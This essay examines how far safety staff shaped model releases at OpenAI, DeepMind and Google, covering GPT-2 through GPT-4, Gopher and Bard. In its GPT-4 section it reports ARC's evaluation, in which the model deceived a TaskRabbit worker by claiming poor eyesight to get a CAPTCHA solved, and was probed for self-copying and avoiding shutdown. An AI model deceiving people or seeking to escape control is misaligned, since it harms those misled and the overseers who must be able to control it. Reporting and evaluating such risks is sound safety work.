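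Altman responded on the stand by describing himself as an "honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*, 2026). He also testified that Musk had wanted to control OpenAI and profit from it (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026). Musk owned a competing AI company, so he had an interest in the outcome. Toner and McCauley also had reasons to defend a decision that had gone badly for them.

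In May 2026 the jury rejected Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The jury did not have to decide whether the DSB had reviewed every model it should have, so the verdict adds little to what is known about the India test and the GPT-4 approvals. Microsoft has acknowledged the missing review in India. The claims about what Altman told the directors and Murati rest on other people's accounts, which are fairly consistent with one another.

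### The Preparedness Framework

In December 2023, less than a month after Altman's return, OpenAI published the Preparedness Framework, which put some of these powers in writing. A team led by Aleksander Madry, a computer scientist on leave from MIT, would test OpenAI's most advanced models before release. The team would rate each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and the ability to act autonomously.

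The ratings went to a Safety Advisory Group, which made recommendations to Altman and the directors. Altman and his management team decided whether to release the model, but the directors could overrule them. OpenAI would release only models rated low or medium, according to Firstpost.

Whether OpenAI could release a model depended on its risk rating after safeguards were added. A model that could seriously help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon would be rated "high" without safeguards. If OpenAI trained it to refuse such requests and added filters that caught most of those it failed to refuse, the rating might fall to "medium", and the company could release it. If the rating stayed at "high", OpenAI could continue developing the model but not deploy it. If the rating was "critical", OpenAI had to stop developing it. The result therefore depended heavily on how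 well the testers could judge safeguards that determined users would try to defeat.

The framework improved on the DSB's arrangements by letting outsiders read the rules and check a published rating against them. But it gave the safety staff no veto. The directors could overrule management only if they learned about a problem, which had been the difficulty with GPT-4. Sending the advisory group's findings to the directors as well as to Altman reduced that difficulty, as long as the findings were complete.

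The first big test was GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024. The Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed the safety tests into about a week to meet the launch date, and that staff had been invited to the launch party before the tests were finished. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but conceded that the launch had been stressful for its teams. In August it published a risk rating of medium, based on a borderline result for persuasion. That rating put the model within the rules, but it would be more reassuring if the tests could have delayed the launch.

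OpenAI rewrote the framework in April 2025. It kept only two levels, high and critical, and removed persuasion from the risks it tracks. OpenAI could now release a model with high capability if it judged the safeguards good enough. In July 2025 the company treated ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, as having high capability in biology and chemistry. It said it had no definite evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm, but it applied the extra safeguards as a precaution and released the system.

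That had a real effect on a product and was a reasonable way to handle an uncertain test. The 2025 version also allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own protections stronger than the competitor's. Even so, this exception makes the requirements weakest when companies are racing each other, which is when safety staff are most likely to need them.

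OpenAI also changed who would oversee these decisions. In May 2024, weeks after dissolving Superalignment, it set up a Safety and Security Committee with Altman as one of its leaders (Morris, 2024, *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*). This was open to the obvious objection that the chief executive would be helping to review his own launches. Altman left the committee in September, and Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The other members, according to Fortune (2024), were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

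This committee can delay a release until OpenAI has dealt with the committee's safety concerns, a clearer power than the DSB is known to have had. Its members are directors, so a manager who wants to launch a product doesn't control their jobs. In November 2025 the Associated Press asked Kolter whether the committee had ever stopped a release or required changes to one. He declined to say because its proceedings were confidential.

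## How much say did safety staff have in OpenAI's releases?

OpenAI released GPT-2 three years before its Deployment Safety Board began its reviews, so safety and policy staff influenced early releases in other ways. They helped write the release plans, recruited outside testers and worked on the systems that caught misuse. By 2023 this work had given them a lot of say in how OpenAI released its models and some say in when. They are not publicly known to have stopped any of its main models altogether.

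### GPT-2 in four sizes

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The company released a much smaller version but withheld the full model, its training code and its training data. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) attributed the decision to concern that people could use GPT-2 to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, or mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages.

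Amodei, Clark and Brundage were among the seven authors of the announcement, alongside researchers who had worked on the model. So the safety and policy staff helped plan the release rather than objecting to someone else's plan. The seven called the decision an experiment and weren't sure it was right. They knew that other groups could build the same thing, but hoped that fewer would at first and that the field would have time to discuss what to do.

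By May, OpenAI had turned this into a staged release, publishing larger versions one at a time and studying the effects in between. The table uses OpenAI's later parameter counts, which are slightly higher than its original figures.

| 2019 | Version released | What OpenAI said at the time |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | The full model could help people deceive and abuse others at scale |
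| May | 355 million | Many others could already train a model this good |
| August | 774 million | Readers found its text convincing, and software struggled to detect it |
| November | 1.5 billion | No strong evidence of misuse so far |

Before the May release, staff considered how easily each size of GPT-2 produced coherent text, how much human help it needed, and how soon someone else would publish a similar model. They also gave the larger versions to outside partners, and by August four research institutions were studying them. Among these, Cornell University was testing whether people believed what GPT-2 wrote, and the Middlebury Institute was testing whether extremists could use it.

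In one Cornell test, 72% of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked the best GPT-2 samples, as someone running a disinformation campaign would, so the 72% reflects human selection as well as the model's writing. Middlebury's researchers showed that further training could make GPT-2 produce propaganda for four different ideologies.

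Some of this research affected the final decision. Readers gave the 355-million-parameter model a credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million one 6.72, and the full model 6.91. OpenAI said the small difference between the last two made it more inclined to release the full model. The result could also have counted against the August release of the 774-million model, which accounted for most of the increase.

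OpenAI also published a program that detected about 95% of the full model's text, and warned that this was not accurate enough to use alone. Suppose the program also wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, and that GPT-2 wrote 1 in 100 posts on a website. Of a million posts, the program would correctly flag 9,500 and wrongly flag 49,500, so people would have written about five in six of the flagged posts. OpenAI estimated that a usable detector would need to be at least 99.9% accurate.

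### Was the caution worth it?

Many researchers disliked OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model. Some called it a sensible precaution and others a publicity stunt, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). One AI publication wrote an open letter asking OpenAI to release the model. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) made a more careful case for release, because that side had received little thoughtful attention. It did not claim to have the right answer, and argued that judging such risks required people from several fields and a knowledge of their history.

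The practical objection was that withholding GPT-2 would only briefly delay access to it. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated the model. According to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, two Brown University graduate students with no background in language modelling also replicated it that month. Other organisations had released larger language models by November. OpenAI still finished its staged release to give the field a complete example to learn from.

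OpenAI's staged release had some success as an example. Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington took similar approaches with their own models. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that some researchers still recommended staged release four years later, but describes a case where it failed. Stability AI planned to let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on a website before publishing the model itself, but the model leaked 12 days after the website opened.

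Letting a company choose who gets early access can also distort the testing. Researchers who depend on the company for access may worry about losing it if they publish embarrassing results. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) therefore proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose the testers. OpenAI chose its own partners for GPT-2 and, later, the outside testers for GPT-4.

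OpenAI's view of its GPT-2 decision has changed. In November 2019 it said it had learned valuable lessons about responsible publication. In 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* described the decision as "outsized caution", suited to a world in which AGI arrives in a sudden leap. Brundage, who had left the company by then, objected that nobody had based the decision on that idea. He complained that OpenAI was making safety concerns sound alarmist unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*).

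Brundage was defending his own work, but the 2019 announcement supports him. The dangers it listed were spam, fake news and impersonation, none of which requires a sudden leap to AGI. The lack of observed misuse might mean that the danger was never serious, or that the model wasn't reliable enough to be worth misusing, which OpenAI suspected at the time.

GPT-2 is the clearest case of safety and policy staff affecting how and when OpenAI released a model. It was also an easy case, because OpenAI had no product to sell and lost little money by waiting nine months.

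### Selling access to GPT-3

GPT-3 was about 100 times as large as GPT-2, and OpenAI never published it for download. On June 11, 2020, the company announced that customers could use it through an API. A customer's software sends text to OpenAI's computers, which run the model and send back its continuation. The customer never has a copy of the model, so OpenAI can monitor how people use it, change the rules or cut someone off. OpenAI couldn't do any of this with GPT-2 once someone had downloaded it.

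OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for choosing an API. Selling access would help pay for its research, including its safety work. Few organisations could afford to run such a large model themselves. An API would also let the company respond to misuse, which was hard to predict. The choice suited the business as well as the safety staff, so OpenAI might well have made it without them.

At first, customers joined a waiting list for a private test of OpenAI's API, which was free for the first two months, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020). By September, anyone who wanted to launch an application also had to pass a review. OpenAI asked who would use it, how risky it was, and how the customer would deal with misuse. An application that let people generate unlimited text on any subject was harder to get approved than one with a narrow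 purpose and a person checking the results.

According to SuperSummary's study guide to *Empire of AI*, a book by the journalist Karen Hao, OpenAI's safety team thought the API was particularly dangerous because GPT-3 was good at writing code. They feared that a program able to write effective code might rewrite its own and escape human control. OpenAI launched the API anyway. The team kept asking for tighter controls and was "largely overruled", which contributed to the departures later that year.

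Hao also reports that Amodei, the head of safety, had argued for training GPT-3 as quickly as possible, using all 10,000 chips in a new Microsoft supercomputer. Some colleagues preferred to scale up more gradually. Amodei wanted OpenAI to get ahead of its rivals and then hold off on releasing the model, to leave time to make it safe. OpenAI sped up development but did not delay the release as he wanted.

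Amodei's plan depended on keeping control of the release, and once the model existed, colleagues had good reasons to sell it. The API's controls also did not stop competitors from learning that large models worked. According to Hao, the launch made other large technology companies more interested in building such models.

The safety team's fear about self-rewriting code looks exaggerated in hindsight. GPT-3 could write short programs, but it could not change its own parameters through the API, and nothing like what the team feared happened. The team may have had better arguments that the study guide leaves out. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention any internal disagreement, so the evidence of one comes mainly from Hao's interviews.

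### Opening the door wider

By March 2021, more than 300 applications were using GPT-3, according to VentureBeat. OpenAI dropped the waiting list for GPT-3 on November 18 of that year, saying that improved safeguards made this possible (OpenAI, 2021). Its newer models followed instructions better, developers could use a free filter to catch harmful text, and OpenAI still reviewed applications before they went live.

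The company also published a list of banned content, including hate speech, political campaigning and malware. It banned adult content partly because its filter couldn't reliably tell acceptable uses from harmful ones, and said it hoped to allow some acceptable uses as the filter improved.

In OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), Brundage, Leike and six colleagues wrote that they had expected people to use GPT-3 for political disinformation. The hundreds of people they stopped from misusing it often had other purposes, such as advertising dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies. OpenAI had to adjust its rules and detection systems, which it had aimed at the dangers its researchers predicted.

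As one of its original safeguards, OpenAI capped the length of GPT-3's answers, because earlier disinformation campaigns had involved people writing long articles by hand. When the company let a few customers generate longer text, it found that the cap had made little difference to how often people broke the rules. Staff came to think that short posts promoting misleading content might be the bigger risk.

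This is good evidence for OpenAI's policy of learning from limited releases, since an internal study would probably not have predicted those uses. Brundage and colleagues also admitted that OpenAI had filtered toxic text from GPT-3's training data less heavily than it would have for a product, because it thought of GPT-3 as an internal research project at the time. They said the company had also been slow to deal with some kinds of misuse because it had no clear policy on them.

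The post has no figures for how often misuse occurred or how much of it OpenAI missed. It also can't show that the same approach would work for a much more capable model. Robert Trager, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, told Nolan that gradual deployment works best when a company releases models often and changes little each time. If the next model is very different, experience with the last one is less useful.

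### The launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, as a "research preview", which meant that users should expect mistakes and that OpenAI wanted their feedback. The label also made the launch seem less important than it turned out to be. Anyone could sign up for free, without telling OpenAI what they planned to use it for.

OpenAI released ChatGPT about two weeks after executives ordered it. In February 2023 the New York Times reported that employees had been preparing to release GPT-4 when, in mid-November 2022, executives told them to put out a chatbot first. Some executives worried that a rival would launch one before GPT-4 was ready, and thought feedback on an older model would help them improve the new one. OpenAI already had an unreleased chatbot to work from, so employees did not have to build one from scratch in those two weeks.

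One could reasonably argue that ChatGPT's launch added little risk. Customers had been using similar models through the API for months, and OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to refuse some harmful requests. A check for new dangerous abilities would probably have found few. But a free website reaches far more people than a tool for programmers, including students who use it for homework and people who believe whatever it says. Competitors also learned from the launch how many people wanted such a product.

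Safety researchers had developed ChatGPT's main training method, and OpenAI used its experience with the API to design the safeguards. But there is little sign that safety staff had much say over when it launched. Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in 2023 that the launch was so low-key that some employees in safety roles didn't realise it had happened. That may partly be because people expected little from it. Toner said the board learned of the launch on Twitter, so the directors couldn't object in advance either.

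ChatGPT gave OpenAI the feedback its executives wanted. Users flagged false answers, and OpenAI used these reports to train GPT-4 to make things up less often. On the company's own tests, GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding false claims about the world. OpenAI could have collected such feedback from a smaller test, though probably less of it and more slowly.

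### Testing GPT-4

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and launched it on March 14, 2023. Before the launch, the company spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements, according to its *GPT-4 System Card*, a public account of the model's risks and what OpenAI had done about them.

More than 50 outside experts in fields such as cybersecurity, chemistry, law and education helped red-team GPT-4, deliberately trying to make it fail or cause harm. They began in August and tested both early versions and later ones that had some safeguards. One expert connected the model to tools for searching chemistry papers and buying compounds. The model found a purchasable alternative to a leukaemia drug, which raised the worry that someone could use the same method to look for substitutes for dangerous chemicals.

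The experts' findings helped OpenAI decide what to measure and how to retrain the model. One of the training methods worked like this:

1. Staff wrote a rubric describing good refusals, bad refusals, harmful answers and safe answers.
2. A copy of GPT-4 read each new answer and decided which description fitted.
3. On requests that were known to be harmful, the model in training earned a reward for refusing. On requests that were known to be safe, it earned a reward for answering.

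Rewarding GPT-4 for answering safe requests mattered because an early version refused too many of them. OpenAI said the method was related to DeepMind's work on its rule-based chatbot, Sparrow, so DeepMind's safety research may have affected a competitor's product.

The finished GPT-4 model was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for banned content. In a test of how models continue passages from the web, it produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. These comparisons are with an older model, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from red-teaming. OpenAI acknowledged that determined users could still get around the safeguards.

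Most of the experts had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and OpenAI said its choice of testers probably skewed the testing toward risks that universities and AI companies already worried about. The company also ran its own adversarial tests on the launch version on March 10, four days before the release. It had tested many similar versions earlier, but four days would have left little time to deal with an unexpected serious problem.

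### Could GPT-4 copy itself?

Christiano's nonprofit, ARC, tested whether GPT-4 could get money and computers, copy itself and avoid being shut down. ARC connected the model to a program that let it run code, reason in writing and give tasks to copies of itself. The researchers then tested it on some of the tasks this would involve, such as setting up a language model on a new server and planning a phishing attack on a particular person.

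In the best-known example, GPT-4 asked a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to block automated programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 reasoned that it should not reveal this and claimed to have poor eyesight. The worker solved the puzzle. The deception was alarming, but it was one step in a much longer task that the model couldn't complete. ARC found the versions it tested ineffective at copying themselves and gathering resources.

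The test had serious limits. ARC couldn't train the model further for the task, which might have improved its performance. It also didn't test the version OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and solve some problems better. OpenAI said ARC would need to do both to judge the released model reliably. OpenAI still launched GPT-4, judging that it was "probably not yet capable" of copying itself without help.

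That conclusion was reasonable, since the early versions had done badly. But it was OpenAI's judgement to make, and nothing public suggests that ARC could have delayed the launch if it had disagreed. ARC's more lasting contribution was showing what a test for this kind of danger could look like.

### The forecasters' six months

OpenAI was also worried that GPT-4 would make companies race each other and neglect safety. It said this was one reason it spent six months on preparations. It then hired forecasters with good records in prediction contests and asked how changes to the launch would affect the race. They predicted that waiting another six months would ease the race, as would publicising GPT-4 less than GPT-3.

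OpenAI launched without the extra six months. It didn't publish how large an effect the forecasters expected, and it called the method experimental, so the forecast alone doesn't prove that waiting would have been right. A delay would also have kept a useful model from users and might have let a rival launch first. But OpenAI had asked a good question about timing, and it didn't publicly explain why it went ahead when the answer favoured waiting.

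OpenAI added that recent launches had shown that quiet publicity has limited effect when a new ability is easy for people to use. It didn't name the launches, but ChatGPT fits the description. OpenAI was holding back GPT-4 partly to avoid a race during the same months that it launched ChatGPT, which did more than any other product to start one. During that period, some users in India also received an early version of GPT-4 through the Bing test that bypassed the DSB.

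Safety work may not account for the whole six months either. OpenAI would have needed some of that time anyway to turn GPT-4 into a product, and the same training made the model both safer and more helpful. A fair guess is that the safety effort delayed GPT-4 by between a few weeks and six months, though it's hard to be more precise without the company's original schedule.

### Was any release stopped?

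OpenAI cut off customers who misused GPT-3, banned whole categories of content, and reviewed applications before launch, rejecting some on safety grounds. But these decisions only concerned what customers could do with a model that OpenAI had already decided to sell.

OpenAI came closest to withholding a main model with GPT-2, which it released in full after nine months. It has kept GPT-3 and GPT-4 on its own computers, which prevents some misuse but also protects its business. It may have dropped other models or features over safety concerns without saying so.

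Perhaps none of these models was dangerous enough to stop. GPT-2 didn't flood the internet with propaganda, and GPT-4 didn't copy itself. Safety staff with the power to block releases would probably have been wrong to block GPT-3 because it might rewrite its own code. On this view, OpenAI released the models because it judged the risks well, not because its safety staff had little say.

That defence is more convincing for the harm each model did directly than for its effect on competition. Safety staff could make a model refuse more requests, or limit who used it, without OpenAI losing its lead. OpenAI might have lost that lead by waiting longer to release ChatGPT or GPT-4, and it went ahead with both releases.

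## Why did DeepMind hold back its language models, and why did Google then hurry?

DeepMind had built Gopher, a language model larger than GPT-3, by December 2020. It announced Gopher a year later and never released it to the public. Google, which Alphabet also owns, was withholding its chatbots from the public too. Both companies were more cautious than OpenAI until ChatGPT became a hit. Google then opened its own chatbot to the public in less than four months, over the objections of some of its staff.

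### What DeepMind published

DeepMind's language model Gopher had 280 billion parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* lists Gopher as the first model better than GPT-3 and dates it to seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3. Outsiders learned about Gopher on December 8, 2021, when DeepMind (2021) published a paper on it alongside one on the risks of language models.

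Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) reported in *Scaling Language Models* that DeepMind's Gopher model beat the best earlier language models on about 81% of the tasks where a comparison was possible. They named DeepMind's own researchers as the intended users and wrote, "We will not make this model available publicly." DeepMind also withheld the training text and the software used to clean it.

However, the paper revealed a lot about the method. It listed the dimensions of the network and the mix of training text, which was 48% web pages from DeepMind's own collection and 27% books. It also described mistakes, such as storing the model's parameters with too few digits, so that many of the tiny adjustments made during training had no effect. Keeping a more precise copy fixed this. A competitor with enough money could have avoided some trouble by reading the paper.

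In the year between training Gopher and publishing the results, the researchers spent some of the time testing the model on 152 tasks and examining it for bias and toxic language. If that work and the writing took three or four months, then DeepMind chose to wait for most of the year.

Gopher could already hold a conversation. When the researchers gave it a written description of a polite and respectful assistant, it answered questions in that role. In a conversation about cell biology, it got most things right and supplied a correct Wikipedia link. In another, it named the wrong winner of the 2021 US Open women's tennis final, then replied that it had no doubts about its answers. Further training on conversations didn't seem to help, since people liked both versions equally across 1,400 ratings. DeepMind therefore had a chatbot a year before ChatGPT, but it was unreliable and had not been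 trained on human feedback.

In early 2022, DeepMind published Chinchilla, its research on getting a more capable model from the same amount of computing. The computing needed to train a model is roughly proportional to

parameters × tokens

where tokens are the words and pieces of words the model learns from. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens. A model with a quarter as many parameters could learn from four times as much text, or 1.2 trillion tokens, for about the same cost. The Chinchilla research showed that the smaller model would be better, and that many of the industry's leading models were too big for the amount of text they had learned from. DeepMind kept the model, but any competitor could use the finding.

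Later that year, DeepMind did the same with Sparrow, its rule-following chatbot. It published the rules and test results but didn't let the public talk to Sparrow.

### Google's unreleased chatbots

Google built a chatbot called Meena in 2020 and followed it with LaMDA. Two of the researchers involved, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, had a program that could debate philosophy, chat about television and make up puns about cows and horses. By early 2021 they were pressing Google to release it, according to *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Fox Business. Management stalled, and both men left that year to start their own company.

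The Meena team had also wanted to put the model into Google Assistant. Executives objected that it didn't meet Google's standards for safety and fairness, according to *How AI Kingpins Lost the Chatbot War*, which also drew on the Journal's reporting.

| System | Company | First built or published | What outsiders received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meena | Google | 2020 | Research only |
| Gopher | DeepMind | Built by December 2020 | A detailed paper in December 2021 |
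| LaMDA | Google | 2021 | Research, then Bard, a chatbot based on it, in 2023 |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | Early 2022 | A paper explaining how to train models more efficiently |
| Sparrow | DeepMind | 2022 | A paper with the rules and test results |

### Why hold them back?

When DeepMind withheld Gopher, it gave safety reasons. Rae and colleagues warned against using the model in products without further work on safety and fairness, and found that larger models were more likely to respond to toxic prompts with toxic text. They thought developers could deal with many harms after the main training, through further training, monitoring, and controlled or staged release. The main training of a large model costs so much that developers rarely do it, so they are slow to correct mistakes made at that stage. Their paper came out a year before ChatGPT, so DeepMind can't have invented these reasons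 to excuse falling behind.

Geoffrey Irving, the paper's last author, has since said that DeepMind withheld the code, data and parameters for a similar reason, to limit the spread of things that could cause harm without more alignment work.

Chinchilla fits this explanation less well. In an interview that TIME published in January 2023, Hassabis said DeepMind's internal ethics board had discussed whether it would be unethical to publish the research, because less scrupulous companies could use it to release more powerful systems without proper safeguards. DeepMind published it anyway, partly because "we weren't the only people to know" about the finding. That may have been true, but a company can nearly always say this when several labs are close to the same discovery. If DeepMind was worried that careless companies would build powerful models, it was strange to publish a more efficient way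 to train them.

Google also had its reputation to protect. In 2015 its Photos service labelled pictures of a Black software developer and his friend as gorillas. Three years later, Google said it had not fixed the underlying technology and had instead removed the results for "gorilla", "chimp" and "monkey". It later faced heavy criticism for pushing out Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led its ethical AI team. *How AI Kingpins Lost the Chatbot War* links this criticism to the executives' refusal to put Meena into Assistant. But Gebru left in December 2020 and Mitchell in February 2021, so the criticism can't explain any refusal earlier in 2020.

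Executives also feared that a chatbot could hurt Google's search advertising business, worth more than $200 billion, according to *Why a Google search revolution never happened*, Search Engine Land's summary of the Journal's article. Someone who gets an answer from a chatbot has less reason to look at a page of links and advertisements. Google still wanted to keep Bard separate from search in March 2023, when Bard's head told employees that it was "a collaborative A.I. service" and "not search", as Mollman (2023) reported in *Google's head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees*.

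A wish to protect its search business would explain both Google's caution and its later hurry. Google could protect search by waiting while no competitor offered a good chatbot, but waiting became a risk once Microsoft planned to put OpenAI's technology into Bing. Concern about safety would not have given Google a reason to speed up. However, protecting search doesn't explain much about why DeepMind held back Gopher, which it could have shared with university researchers at little risk to Google's advertising.

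Some leaders were also more interested in research than in products. In February 2023, Hassabis told a Swiss newspaper that his "research soul" was disappointed by how inelegant language AI had turned out to be (Fulterer 2023, *Deepmind founder Demis Hassabis*, translated). This is plausible, since he had made DeepMind famous with board games and protein structures. In November 2022, Zoubin Ghahramani, a senior Google researcher, had responded to the excitement over OpenAI's image generator by saying, "We're not in this to get the 'likes' and the clicks, right?" In the same answer, he admitted that it was "a little bit annoying" because Google had developed much of the technology (MarketBeat 2023). A preference for research would explain why DeepMind didn't build a chatbot for consumers, but not why it kept Gopher from other scientists.

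Hiding its best ideas from competitors was probably not DeepMind's main aim in 2021 and 2022. In the TIME interview, Hassabis complained about "freeloaders", including unnamed countries, who read published research and contribute nothing, and he suggested that AI companies might soon have to publish less openly. But he was describing a future change, and DeepMind had published Chinchilla less than a year before the interview.

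Hassabis gave that interview in November 2022, weeks before ChatGPT came out, according to TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*. So he was not reacting to ChatGPT's success when he urged competitors not to move fast and break things. The article based on the interview compares Sparrow with ChatGPT, and that part must have been written after the launch. According to the article, DeepMind was still working on features ChatGPT lacked, such as citing sources, and hoped to start a private test of Sparrow in 2023.

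Safety concerns and a preference for research seem to best explain why DeepMind held back Gopher. Google's executives probably worried more about the company's reputation and its search business, although the evidence for this comes mostly from one newspaper's unnamed sources.

### Was it the safety team's doing?

None of these accounts credits DeepMind's safety team with the decision to keep the models private. Hassabis said the ethics board, the Institutional Review Committee, had discussed Chinchilla. Its members came from all parts of the company. Lila Ibrahim, who chaired the committee, told TIME that DeepMind's executives made the final decision when members disagreed.

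The closest link to the safety team is Irving, who had helped invent AI safety via debate at OpenAI. The Gopher paper gave his email address for questions about the model and called safety "a central motivation" for the work. It argued that methods such as debate need language models that can follow a human discussion. So safety researchers helped build Gopher, and one of them later explained why DeepMind withheld it. They may also have persuaded executives not to release it, but there is no public evidence that the two groups disagreed.

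Irving has also said that GPT-3 gave DeepMind an organisational push to build a model of Gopher's size. So OpenAI was already influencing what DeepMind built in 2020, even if it wasn't influencing what DeepMind released.

### Code red

By December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's launch, Google's leaders had declared a "code red". Insurance Journal's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) reports that they then became willing to take more risk, and decided that the public might forgive a product's faults if the company called it an "experiment". The article is a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation, which drew on internal documents and the accounts of 18 current and former workers.

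That month Jen Gennai, who led AI governance at Google, met with the group responsible for upholding the company's AI principles. Google scored each product's readiness in several areas. Gennai told the group that products would still need 100% in some areas, such as child safety, but that for fairness (Google's term for reducing bias), "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough for a launch, rather than 99%. It isn't clear how Google calculated these scores, so the size of the change is hard to judge. But she suggested the lower standard because of competition, and nobody claimed that biased answers had become less harmful.

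At the end of January, one of Google's AI teams was told in an internal memo to "prioritize working on a response to ChatGPT", according to a CNBC report repeated by Fortune (2023). A spokesperson said only that Google was still testing its technology internally to make sure it was helpful and safe.

Google announced Bard on February 6, 2023. In the promotional material, Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, which another telescope had taken years earlier. Alphabet's market value fell sharply after the mistake was noticed. Investors may have been reacting as much to Microsoft's progress as to the mistake, but the episode showed that executives had been right to worry about Google's reputation.

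Hassabis still urged caution in early March, arguing that developers should use the scientific method to understand their systems before releasing them, according to Axios' *AI leader says field's new territory is promising but risky* (2023). DeepMind was still planning a wider release of Sparrow that year, but it never happened. On March 21, Google began letting the public sign up for Bard.

### What Google's staff said about Bard

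Google had asked employees to try Bard shortly before its public release. One called it "a pathological liar". Another found that its advice on landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and a third found that its answers about scuba diving could cause serious injury or death. In February an employee wrote in an internal message group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message, and many agreed that Bard contradicted itself or got simple facts badly wrong.

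In March, members of Gennai's team concluded in a risk evaluation that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that she overruled the evaluation. Gennai replied that the decision was not hers alone. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and sent the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a "limited experimental launch" with stronger safeguards and disclaimers.

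These accounts differ on who made the decision, but in all of them the launch went ahead after reviewers had warned against it. If Gennai's version is right, the reviewers could only advise, but the people who chose to launch knew about the warning and so were better informed than OpenAI's directors were about the launch of ChatGPT.

Employees also said managers had told safety and ethics staff not to get in the way of the new AI products. Two said ethics reviews were almost entirely voluntary, except for research papers, Google Cloud's work and sensitive subjects such as biometrics and children. In 2021 Google had promised to double its AI ethics team, but its responsible AI team lost at least three people in the January 2023 layoffs, including its head of governance and programs. Google said responsible AI remained a top priority and that it was still investing in the teams that applied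 its principles.

Critics were probably more willing than satisfied employees to talk to a reporter. Some people at Google defended the launch, saying the company had done enough checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager who worked on Google's chatbots until 2020, saw some good in the pressure from OpenAI. Another former employee recalled that before the code red, Google's engineers could hardly access its most advanced models and often tested ideas on other companies' systems instead.

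The overruled reviewers worked for Google's responsible innovation group. DeepMind's alignment researchers were in a separate company and don't appear in the account, so Bard's launch is evidence of how Alphabet treated internal warnings but provides little evidence of how much influence DeepMind's safety team had.

### One company

That separation ended in April 2023. After ChatGPT's success, Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, merged DeepMind with Google Brain, Google's other main AI lab. Hassabis took charge of the combined company, Google DeepMind, which TIME later said gave him more power.

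Before the merger, DeepMind could keep Sparrow private while another part of Alphabet launched Bard. Afterwards, Hassabis could no longer leave competing with OpenAI to the rest of Google, because his organisation was now responsible for that as well as for most of Alphabet's advanced AI research. But the merger also brought DeepMind's safety researchers closer to models that millions of people would use, which gave them a better chance of influencing those models.

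### Did the delay do any good?

DeepMind spent a year deciding how and when to tell the public about Gopher. Google announced Bard 68 days after ChatGPT's launch and opened it to the public 43 days later. Google held back until a competitor released a popular product, and in its own memo it gave ChatGPT as the reason for the new priority. This is only one case, but it was the first serious commercial test.

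Even a temporary delay can be useful. According to Rethink Priorities, nobody made a model as good as GPT-3 openly available until Meta released OPT-175B in May 2022. If DeepMind had released Gopher as soon as it was ready, anyone with enough hardware could have had a better model almost a year and a half earlier. DeepMind's secrecy kept a powerful system from people who might have misused it, though OpenAI's experience with GPT-3 suggests that many of them would have used it for things like advertising dubious medical products.

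DeepMind also used the time to test automated red-teaming on Gopher and develop the rules for Sparrow. OpenAI later used a method related to Sparrow's in training GPT-4. But DeepMind could have done this work while giving outsiders limited access, as OpenAI did with GPT-3. By keeping its models private, it gave up the chance to learn how people would actually misuse them.

The largest possible benefit of holding back was to delay the AI race. A Google chatbot in 2021 might have attracted money and competitors more than a year before ChatGPT did. Christiano's and his main critic's guesses about how much sooner powerful AI would arrive because of ChatGPT ranged from one week to sixteen. Meena was a weaker product, so releasing it early would probably have had a smaller effect. By these estimates, Google's caution delayed powerful AI by a few months at most, and a delay helps only if someone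 uses the time to prepare. Outsiders had little reason to prepare, since for most of 2021 they didn't know that Gopher existed.

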